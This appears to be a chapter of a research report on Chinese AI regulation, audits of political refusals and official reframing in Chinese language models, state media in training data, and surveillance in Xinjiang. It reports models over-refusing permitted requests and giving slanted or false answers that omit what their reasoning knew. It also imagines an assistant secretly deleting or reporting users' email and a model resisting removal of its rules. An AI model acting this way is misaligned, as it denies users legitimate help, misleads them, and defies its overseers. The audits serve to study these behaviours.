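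After this first stage, a model can continue almost any text, including a call to revolution. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it behaves in a particular way. People write or grade sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the approved ones more likely. The standard recommends that the examples used for safety cover all 31 risks, and at least one reviewer must approve each example. For examples that teach ordinary skills, a spot check is enough, but if it turns up illegal content, the developer has to discard the whole batch.

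Before release, the developer tests the model against three banks of questions, which it must update at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

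For the 90 percent test, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions, so a model can pass with 100 bad answers. The test is stricter than the pass rate suggests, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A developer cannot pass by adding a strict filter to an unrestricted model. It has to train the restrictions into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once the model is in service, filters can catch some of the remaining failures.

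The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, national image and "heroic martyrs", as well as customs, geography and health. Under the standard, a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to extract illegal content, so a chatbot that refuses every question mentioning the Party does not comply.

An assessor might, for example, ask a model, "Why does China have only one ruling party?" The question concerns the political system, so it belongs in the bank of questions to answer, and a refusal would count towards the 5 percent limit. If the answer gives the official view but adds that the Party imprisons people who try to organise rivals, the assessor may decide that it harms the national image. An answer that presents Party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism and describes the civil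 wars before 1949 would meet both requirements. The developer therefore has a reason to train the model towards the official explanation, and users may not realise that the fluent answer they receive leaves anything out.

By contrast, the request "Write a leaflet urging people to end one-party rule" is incitement under the standard, and the model should refuse it. A crude rule against the words "one party" would block both requests. The developer can train the model to distinguish them by fine-tuning it on pairs of examples that share a subject but differ in what the user wants, rewarding an answer to one and a refusal of the other.

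Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. In a sample of 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and at most 15 of the harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions applies across all subjects combined, so a model can refuse most of those about politics and still pass. If 25 of the harmless questions were about the political system, for example, a model that refused 15 of them and answered all the other harmless questions would pass. A model that refused all 25 would fail, with a refusal rate of 8.3 percent.

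### Registration and monitoring

Under Article 17 of the 2023 measures, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning that it could sway opinion or help people to organise. This probably covers every general chatbot. Officials can ask the company to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

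Many companies register their AI services. The Cyberspace Administration added 73 generative AI services to its list in the last two months of 2025, according to *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird. *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig 2026) gives a total of 748 national filings by the end of that year, but the figure comes from a ChatGPT answer. It is harder to establish how carefully officials examine each filing. CSET doubts that they can enforce the standard's stricter provisions when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

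The developer's duties continue after release. The standard requires the developer to screen what users type and to suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. A developer preparing for assessment should have a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with 200 or more for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, and update the library at least once a week. Human monitors must keep up with national policy. Even a model that runs on a phone must have a keyword filter and keep safety logs.

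If illegal content gets through, Article 14 of the measures requires the company to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the incident. The company must also report users it finds using the service for illegal activities. Business Standard reports that a 2025 rule also requires companies to add visible labels and hidden identifiers to AI-generated material.

The weekly and monthly updates matter for lock-in because they keep models aligned with the Party's current line, even when that line changes. If the Party praises a general on Monday and expels him on Friday, companies have to change what their services say about him, and the rules give them a routine for doing so. Today's rules therefore give the leadership a great deal of power over what people read, but don't commit the leadership itself to any particular beliefs.

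### What changed in 2026

The 2023 measures remain in force, and regulators have added to them. The most important addition covers AI companions, which are services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact. These rules took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026).

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new rules that extend political control. They ban content that promotes historical nihilism, which is one of the seven dangers in Document No. 9 but is not named in Article 4 of the 2023 measures. They also require training data to comply with the core socialist values, whereas the 2023 measures apply that duty to providing and using a service. It seems unclear how companies would comply, and Geopolitechs' *What's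 in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* said that turning a similar clause in the draft into concrete steps would be a major challenge. A company can check whether a document incites rebellion, but it would struggle to judge whether apolitical text, such as posts on a cookery forum, complies with a value like patriotism.

Much of the regulation has little to do with the Party's security. Providers may not offer virtual partners to children. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and step in when someone seems suicidal. Singer and Sheehan (2026) think the draft significantly expands Chinese AI regulation beyond its early focus on controlling information. The regulation excludes work assistants, educational services and general question-answering, so most ordinary chatbots remain under the 2023 rules.

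China had no dedicated AI statute at the start of 2026, as lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun pointed out in January. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, contains a general article on AI. As translated in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, the article commits the state to support algorithms, training data and computing power and to strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. It sets no new political test for models, though DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* suggests that it might prepare the way for more regulation.

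A broader change may come from a revision of the rules on internet services, which date from 2000. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft for comment in July 2026. Article 3, in Xinhua's text of the draft, would require anyone providing an internet service to uphold the Party's leadership as well as the core socialist values. This requirement is more direct than those the 2023 measures place on AI companies. According to Yicai's summary, a new section on AI services would forbid companies to use algorithms to disrupt online opinion or evade supervision.

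### Why companies restrict more than the state asks

The 5 percent limit suggests that regulators do not want chatbots to refuse every political question. But companies have the same reason to block too much that official censors do. Article 9 of the 2023 measures makes a company responsible, as the producer, for whatever its model writes. If a forbidden answer spreads online, officials can order changes or, in a serious case, suspend the service, while a needless refusal at worst loses the company a customer.

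A company gains *v* from a useful answer and loses *L* from a forbidden one. If a question has probability *p* of producing a forbidden answer, the company does better to refuse whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*v*. If *L* is 100,000 times *v*, to use an invented figure, the company should refuse any question with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a forbidden answer. With any large ratio, it will refuse many questions that are almost certainly harmless.

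Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* and add that the state and the company have different incentives to allow criticism. An authoritarian government can benefit from letting people complain, because complaints reveal corrupt officials and failing policies. A company bears the risk of allowing complaints but gets none of that benefit, so it may find it easier to refuse broadly than to reproduce the state's finer distinctions. Regulators would also have trouble noticing the excessive refusals, because only the user who asked sees a chatbot's refusal, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts.

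The fines are too small to explain much of this caution. Under the companion rules, they reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. Losing the right to operate is a far worse penalty. The July draft would strengthen this threat with a blacklist of serious offenders, whom regulators could restrict or ban from providing internet services, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026).

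Competition discourages companies from making chatbots that refuse too much, because they lose customers. But all the large Chinese companies face similar penalties, and most people use chatbots for homework or work emails, so a company can be very cautious about politics without losing many customers.

### Where the rules do not apply

The 2023 measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A bank can therefore run a model for its own staff without registering it under the measures, and a Chinese company that serves only customers in Brazil is also exempt. The measures apply to access sold through a programming interface if the service reaches the mainland public. They apply equally to foreign companies, and the authorities can block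 foreign services that break the rules.

In practice, the restrictions can apply where the law does not. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions in the system that serves a model from restrictions in its weights. A keyword filter on a company's servers in Hangzhou affects only people who use those servers. Restrictions trained into the weights stay with the model, so they also affect someone in Berlin who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter). The 90 percent test gives developers a reason to put restrictions in the weights, and maintaining a second, unrestricted version for foreigners would cost extra. Users can remove some of these restrictions by training the model further, if they know about them and have the skill.

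The exemption for internal use probably also covers much of the AI that would matter most to the Party's hold on power. A model that helps police analysts search through reports is not offered to the public, and the police would want it to discuss protests frankly and in detail rather than refuse.

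## What tests of Chinese AI models find

Chinese rules describe in general terms what a model should refuse, and each developer decides exactly which requests its model will refuse. Researchers can work out these choices by sending models many requests and counting the refusals. The most detailed test of this kind builds on an older study of how Chinese censors treat what people write online.

### Criticism and organising

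*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) compared two theories of what the censors are trying to do. The first is that they remove posts that make the government look bad. The second is that they remove posts that might help people act together, whatever those posts say about the government. If the second theory is right, censors should delete a post that praises the government during a street protest, which they should leave alone under the first.

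The researchers wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors, who mostly read posts by hand, could remove them. The software later checked which posts had disappeared. The researchers collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Even scathing criticism of the country's leaders was no more likely to disappear than other posts. Posts about protests, or about events that might lead to protests, were more likely to disappear, whether they supported or attacked the government.

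A government has good reason to make this distinction, since complaints are useful to it and people who are angry separately can't do much. Protesting is dangerous for the first few people but safer in a crowd, so people tend to join when they expect others to. Posts that create this expectation can turn private anger into a movement. But the data come from before Xi took power, so they don't show how much criticism censors tolerate now.

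### The same request in different places

Liu and colleagues tested in September 2026 whether AI models make the same distinction. They wrote requests from an "ordinary citizen" who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful, and varied three features:

- **Place.** The request named cities in China, cities in a foreign democracy, or invented towns.
- **Collective-action potential.** This is how far a request helps people organise together rather than only state an opinion. The citizen wanted either to organise something, such as a petition drive or a one-day strike, or to research and write something alone.
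- **Support or opposition.** The citizen either backed the government's policy or opposed it.

With 18 policy topics, this gave 216 political requests. Within each set of three places, only the city names and the name of the government changed. One set about a pension reform, for example, named Chengdu and Xi'an in the first version and Paris and Toulouse in the second. Another 12 requests, such as one about a charity book drive, had no political content.

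They sent the requests to ten models. Four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The other two were small open-weight models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, which the researchers analysed separately. For the two main groups, the percentages of political requests refused in English were:

| Type of request | Chinese models | US models |
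|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1 | 22.9 |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Help with organising | 59.7 | 15.0 |
| Help with expressing an opinion | 32.6 | 0.5 |

The place a request concerned had the largest effect on refusals. Chinese models refused requests about China 62 percentage points more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign democracy, so a general tendency to refuse political requests can't explain the result. For example, Kimi offered a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

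The Chinese models also refused requests for help with organising more often than requests for help with expressing opinions, even when the organising supported the government. Among pro-government requests, the refusal rate rose from 23.6% for opinions to 53.7% for organising. Among anti-government requests, it rose from 41.7% to 65.7%. The models therefore refused citizens who wanted to rally others behind a government policy more often than citizens who wanted to criticise the policy on their own. This resembles the Party's attitude to corruption, which it fights itself but does not want citizens to campaign against independently.

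The models were less selective than the censors of 2011, however, since they refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-organising 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most requests about political organising in China. The broad refusals of the other three therefore reflect how their developers trained or filtered them, rather than an inability to understand the request. The developers' fear of punishment would explain such caution, but so would safety training on other subjects that made the models more likely to refuse anything that looked sensitive. The experiment can't separate these causes.

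The results also differed widely between companies. Doubao refused requests about organising 49 points more often than requests about opinion, and Qwen 42 points more often, but DeepSeek refused them slightly less often. Some of the average effect may not be political, because the Chinese models were also 8 points more likely to refuse help with organising an apolitical event. That leaves about 19 points specific to politics. A statistical test that accounts for the small number of models, four, gives a 26% chance of seeing an effect this large if no real effect existed. The effect of place is much better established, since it was large in all four models.

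### Comparisons between Chinese and American models

Liu and colleagues used a separate set of harmful requests to test whether Chinese models are distinctively political in what they refuse, as one might conclude from the table. Half the requests were political, such as asking for help rigging an election or staging a coup, and half concerned other harms of similar severity, such as hacking.

Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and American models 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. For requests involving other harms, the rates were 100% and 94.3%, a gap of 5.7 points. The gap was 18.4 points wider for political requests, but with only eight models, a difference this large could easily be chance. The researchers tried all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese", and 24.3% of them produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). When they left out GPT-4o and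 Gemini, the difference disappeared. In this test, too, a high refusal rate is weak evidence of bad politics, because most people would want a chatbot to refuse to help with a coup.

American models also refused more of the requests set in China (22.9%) than of those set elsewhere (almost none). This may be because they have learned that organising in China can get the user arrested. If so, concern for users might also explain part of the Chinese models' behaviour, though the effect of location was nearly three times as large in those models.

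When the researchers repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese, the effect of organising stayed about the same, but the difference in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad fell from 62 points to 18. Evasion replaced some of the refusals. About 23% of the political answers in Chinese gave heavily qualified or partial help, compared with 2% in English. Counting those answers as unhelpful raises the difference to 32 points, still about half the English figure. Testing these models only in English, or counting only refusals, would give a misleading idea of what people in China see.

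### Questions about Chinese politics

Users are less likely to ask a chatbot to organise a strike than to ask who someone is or what happened in a particular year. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 such questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking each question 100 times. They took the questions from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages.

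When questioned in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the questions, while the American models refused at most 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, some of which were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

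Weaker technology might explain some of the errors, and differences in training text some of the refusals. But the gap in refusals narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, for which the official account is easy to find in China. That is hard to explain if Chinese models are simply worse or more cautious. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, ChatGLM, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. The rules might therefore have increased refusals, but Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate. Most of their models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

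*InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates caution from censorship in a similar way, using 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten of the 19 models tested treated these claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving these claims than with ordinary political requests. Models from two Chinese developers showed signs of political censorship, which accounted for some of their refusals.

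An audit of DeepSeek-R1 found far fewer outright refusals than Pan and Xu did. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored Chinese articles. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the two. The service blocked the exchange or returned nothing for only 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic, but the final answer contained none of its key words. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China.

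Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused about 36% of their questions, compared with 1.9% in Qiu and colleagues' study. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Pan and Xu counted any reply in which the model said it could not answer, whereas Qiu and colleagues counted only error messages and blank replies. A polite "let's talk about something else" would fall into Qiu and colleagues' second group. Their topics were also broader and included public health, education and the economy. Key words are a crude measure, since a good answer can use synonyms, but the comparison with R1's own reasoning shows that the model sometimes left out relevant material it had.

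### From refusal to reframing

Newer models may refuse less because they have learned to give the official account instead. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked nine open-weight models 32 sensitive questions about China and compared the answers with their answers to matching questions about other countries, pairing Tiananmen, for example, with the Kent State shootings. Over three generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while scores for pro-Party slant rose to the top of the scale. An AI judge assigned the scores, and such judges often disagreed with a human on the finer distinctions. Small tests can also mislead. When Frank screened 46 models with eight questions each, special treatment of China appeared widespread, but with 32 questions it was limited to a few Chinese models.

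Models that interpret pictures show a similar trend. For *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues showed 200 politically sensitive images to seven Chinese models and two others, and also asked about some of the subjects by name. Two AI judges assessed 21,708 answers. Official framing, such as calling the tanks in the famous 1989 photograph a military parade, rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0% over four generations of Qwen. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Unlike a refusal, a confident description of a parade gives users no reason to look elsewhere.

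Both trends come from one company's models, and the four picture models differed in size and design as well as age, so the trends are weak evidence about Chinese models in general. Yang and colleagues found official framing in 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers and 4.0% of the others', but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Language had a clearer effect. Every model, including the two non-Chinese ones, used official framing more often in Chinese. The real rates may be higher, because three human experts found more official framing than the AI judges did, though the experts agreed with one another less about framing than about refusals.

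Results also depend on how researchers define a neutral answer. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed, and two of them scored zero in both languages. But Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and did most of the scoring, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Many governments' positions would not meet that standard. The passing score for a model was also high, since a Llama model that scored nine out of ten in both languages failed.

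Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have deliberately trained their models to spread propaganda to English speakers, because some models did worse in English. Only three of the six did, two of them by a single question. The failures themselves are more convincing evidence, because some answers used stock official phrases, such as calling Taiwan "an inalienable part of China".

### State media in the training data

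Some of this slant reaches models without any developer intending it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for text from Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

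Waight and colleagues gave an American open-weight model, Llama-2, extra training on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. Human readers compared answers to the same questions without knowing which language each had been prompted in, and rated the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to be more favourable to governments that restrict the press when they answered in the local language. This last result is only a correlation, but the Llama-2 experiment shows that training on such material can make a model's answers more favourable to a government.

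A government that has controlled its newspapers for decades can therefore influence foreign chatbots that its AI rules don't cover. This complicates audits of Chinese models, because some of the models' slant would probably exist even if developers did nothing to shape their political answers.

Developers do shape how their models handle Chinese politics, though. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 before and after fine-tuning. The researchers adjusted the earlier version until its internal activity matched the fine-tuned one's on harmless text. The two versions still matched on other subjects but diverged sharply on sensitive Chinese politics. The same procedure on a pair of Llama-2 models produced no such divergence, so the special treatment of China came from Qwen's fine-tuning.

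### Rules and goals

A refusal suggests that a model follows a rule about its output, but not necessarily that it pursues a goal. Suppose an office assistant built on a Chinese model came across plans for a strike while sorting someone's email. A model with only a rule against helping to organise strikes would carry on sorting, while one with the goal of protecting the Party might report the plans or quietly delete them. The audits don't distinguish these cases, because they examined only the text that the models produced and gave them no opportunity to act.

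Some of the evidence fits a rule about what to say better than a belief in the official account. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contains relevant material that its answers omit, which would be unexpected if it simply believed that account. Frank concludes that models generally keep their knowledge of sensitive subjects and learn a separate policy for how to use it. Liu and colleagues found that strict refusals are often easy to bypass.

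The best evidence for something more like a goal comes from Ko, who quotes R1's reasoning on Taiwan, which includes the statement that it must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle. But this is an aim about how to answer a question, and it doesn't show that the model would do anything for the Party when nobody had asked about Taiwan.

Slanted answers are closer to what people usually mean by values, because they involve judgements. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and then to judge how positive each description was. The models differed by region, but Chinese models aimed at the home market also differed from those aimed at foreign users. This difference makes more sense if Chinese developers adapt their models to different customers and regulators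 than if they all give their models the same values.

The distinction hardly matters for everyday censorship, because a reliable refusal is equally useful to the Party whether the model is following a rule or pursuing a goal. It matters a great deal for lock-in. If a new leadership ordered developers to remove a rule, a model that merely followed rules would have no reason to resist, but one with a lasting goal of keeping the Party's present doctrine in force might. Whether training can produce such a goal is a separate question, and none of these audits provides evidence that a Chinese developer has tried to instill one.

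### Chinese models abroad

Yang and colleagues report that the open-weight model families they tested have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times in total, and that the Chinese families are used more widely than the others. Every downloaded copy includes any restrictions in the weights. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that located DeepSeek-R1's censorship in its weights, and Ko cites the same work as showing that the censorship also passes to smaller models trained on R1's output. A developer who uses one of these smaller models could therefore inherit Chinese restrictions even if the model has a different name.

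Most foreign users would rarely notice these restrictions. Outside China, three of the four Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused only 11% to 13% of requests about political activity, so someone organising a petition in Lisbon would usually get help. The fourth, Doubao, refused 61%, which raised the average to 24%. The restrictions would most affect Chinese citizens abroad and anyone trying to learn about China, including people with no interest in politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao.

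*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes modified versions of R1 that answer the forbidden questions and keep most of the original's ability. It concludes that the censorship is a substantial but partly editable part of what the model has learned. However, a company that uses a Chinese model to write code or summarise invoices has little reason to remove the restrictions. If it later uses the same model in a search engine or a school tutor, the restrictions will affect the people who use those products.

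Releasing models for download spreads the Party's account of China more widely than its regulators could, but it gives the Party little control over the copies. Officials can make a company in Hangzhou update its chatbot when the official line changes, while a copy on a server in Berlin stays as it was when someone downloaded it. If the Party reversed its verdict on a historical event, existing copies would keep repeating the old verdict until their owners replaced them.

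## How digital surveillance works in China, and where it fails

A chatbot can refuse to help with a petition, but people can still organise one by phone. The Party relies on surveillance to find them. It practised surveillance on paper long before it had digital cameras. Human Rights Watch's 2019 study *China's Algorithms of Repression* lists the older tools: the work unit, the *hukou* system that registers each person in one place, and secret political files. They became less effective after 1979, when economic reform let huge numbers of people move around the country and work for private employers. The police ministry began building a national data network around 2000. In 2003 it started to adopt a British model of policing that puts intelligence at the centre of every decision.

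The system that grew out of this collects records, links those about the same person, flags some people as suspicious and sends officials to deal with them. Computers now do much of the work in the first three steps, but officials usually still have to visit the people who are flagged.

### What the state collects and how it joins the records

China publishes no full count of its surveillance cameras. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that outside estimates generally run to hundreds of millions. One estimate puts a single national programme, Skynet, at 600 million cameras, while a state magazine put it at 20 million in 2017. Growth probably explains only part of that gap, and different ways of counting may explain the rest.

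Software can identify a stranger on camera by matching the face to a national identity card, which every citizen has and needs for many public and private services. If the phone company, the petrol station and the police all store the card's number, a computer can combine their records into one profile. Phones also transmit identifying codes that a nearby sensor can record without the owner noticing.

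The authorities monitor online posts through internet companies, which the law requires to police their own users. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship tools to smaller firms, and these tools can delete a banned post within seconds. Ryan and colleagues also read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people for the political and cultural judgement that the software lacks.

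Joining records across departments is harder than collecting them. The "City Brain" in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, is one attempt to join them. It tracks 150 indicators, including emergency calls and breaches of the rubbish rules. A local news outlet reported in 2019 that the system shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police, and by 2021 it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 one town in the district ordered software to scan 2,300 video feeds for illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, but the order did not specify which crowds.

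A city that installs cameras to manage traffic gets much of the equipment for watching protests at little extra cost, because the same network serves both purposes. Many residents will also see benefits. The police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Officials usually justify the cameras as a way to catch criminals, a reason that could appeal to any government.

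### The Xinjiang platform

The best-documented example of the whole process is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police and officials used a phone app to communicate with the platform's central computers. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app dating from November 2017 and had Cure53, a Berlin security firm, reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they could read the app's forms and code but could not see real people's files or the central system.

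Some of the data came from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detect phones. Officials typed in much of the rest after visiting people at home or stopping them in the street. They recorded details such as height, blood type, religious practice and the colour of a person's car. From 2014 the regional government sent some 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to make regular home visits.

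Much of the flagging seems to have followed simple if-then rules. If a woman fills up her brother's car, for example, the station reads the number plate and requires her to swipe her identity card. The platform detects that the car belongs to someone else and sends a local official an "investigative mission" with her details. The official finds out why she was driving the car, chooses a reason from a menu (for example, that she borrowed it), and records whether she seems suspicious. If she does, the police may investigate further.

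Other things that could set off an investigation included:

- using an unusual amount of electricity
- having a phone, identity card or car that had disappeared from the system's view
- leaving the area where one was registered, or staying abroad "too long"
- having any of 51 internet tools, among them WhatsApp and many of the private networks that get around censorship
- being related to someone who had a new phone number or had gone abroad and not returned.

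When the platform recognised a listed person at a checkpoint, officers could receive an instruction through the app to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. One man, whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim, set off an alarm at a shopping centre a week after police released him from detention. Officers told him that the list changed every day and advised him to stay away from public places. Another man had WhatsApp on a phone he had bought abroad. His wife sent the receipt to prove that WhatsApp came with the phone, but the authorities still took him to a political education camp.

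The government says it needs these methods to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered real violence, including a 2014 market bombing in Urumqi, the regional capital. In 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years, but outsiders can't easily check this figure, because the government controls information about the violence and Chinese law defines terrorism very broadly. The app did direct officers to look for violent videos and for the families of suicide bombers. But most of the behaviour it flagged was legal and not clearly connected with violence, and Human Rights Watch concluded that countering real terrorism was not a central goal.

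#### Xinjiang since 2019

Outsiders know less about how the platform works today. The most recent evidence on surveillance in the region comes from government purchases. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) examined contracts and company records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, put the collection at more than 300,000 records. Kondi found much the same kind of system in all four places. Local police bureaus are the main buyers, and their purchases include AI systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Most of the suppliers are Chinese, which limits what foreign sanctions can achieve.

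These records are good evidence that the police are still buying these systems, but we can't tell from a contract which behaviour a system now treats as suspicious or how many people it flags. The consequences for Uyghurs remain severe. Human Rights Watch's August statement, *China* (2026), describes a decade of repression in Xinjiang that amounts to crimes against humanity.

### Why most alarms are false

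The weak clues used by the Xinjiang platform also fit a great many innocent people. Any search for rare individuals in a large population has this problem, whether the government is looking for bombers or for people who might organise a protest. A defender of the platform could argue that the police have to rely on weak clues because people who plan violence hide it.

Here is an invented example. A country has 1 billion adults, of whom 100,000 are organisers the government wants to find. Its system detects 90 percent of them, or 90,000 people, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The share of flags that are right is

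*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of organisers in the population, *d* is the share of organisers the system detects, and *f* is the share of other people it wrongly flags.

| Share of others wrongly flagged | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 99,990 | 47% |

A system that classifies roughly 99 percent of people correctly flags about 10 million people, more than 99 percent of them wrongly. If it raised a hundredth as many false alarms, nearly half its flags would be correct, but it would still miss 10,000 organisers.

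A second check can achieve something similar. Suppose a language model reads the file of everyone on the longer list, keeps 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly keeps 1 percent of the others. That leaves 81,000 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so about 45 percent of the remaining flags are right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both use the same records. If the phone company has registered someone's number under the wrong name, the language model is as likely to make a mistake as a simple rule is.

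Officials could also check everyone on the list themselves. If each case took four hours, about 20,000 people could check 10 million cases in a year. That is expensive, but Xinjiang alone assigned ten times as many officials to home visits. A government that is willing to spend this much, or to punish people without checking, can use a very inaccurate system.

In Xinjiang the authorities seem to have accepted many errors. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that they held up to a million people in camps, and an official instruction that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Even false alarms can help a government that wants people to be afraid. Some people Human Rights Watch interviewed had stopped saying anything of substance to relatives and neighbours, partly because nobody knew exactly what was forbidden. But this fear does little to help the police find the few people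 who really are organising something, and it may lead those people to leave fewer traces.

### What language models have added

The 2017 app could compare two numbers, but a language model can read and summarise a witness statement, a group chat or a year of police reports. It can therefore help with the surveillance work that used to need the most educated staff. According to Ryan and colleagues, many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek models for uses such as predicting risks, analysing data and sending officers to incidents. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu, for example, described a system that analyses suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to deploy officers.

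Companies and local officials both have reasons to exaggerate in these announcements. Companies want to sell their products, and local officials want to look modern when Beijing is promoting AI. Ryan and colleagues warn that some of the abilities described may be marketing or propaganda, and they think the use of generative AI in city surveillance was still at an early stage in late 2025.

Shanghai's "206 System", which the company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics who gained access to it found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, in decisions such as whether to hold someone before trial. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, methods or accuracy.

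Shanghai's prosecutors have also been developing language models for their cases, and they added DeepSeek in March 2025. If the model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form for a superior. AI can hardly raise the conviction rate, which was already 99.7 percent in 2024, with only 418 acquittals. But it can make leniency more work, which gives a prosecutor with a hundred cases to finish a good reason to agree with the model.

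The state has had more difficulty with minority languages. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because few customers would pay for better ones. The government is therefore funding models to track public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, across text, audio and video, and has begun testing some of them. Until these models work well, a private conversation in Uyghur is harder for a machine to understand than one in Mandarin, and the police depend more on Uyghur speakers.

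Demand for this ability is likely to grow. A Chinese law that took effect in the summer of 2026 forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. But they question the common assumption that China already has the systems to do this.

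#### What American AI companies have seen

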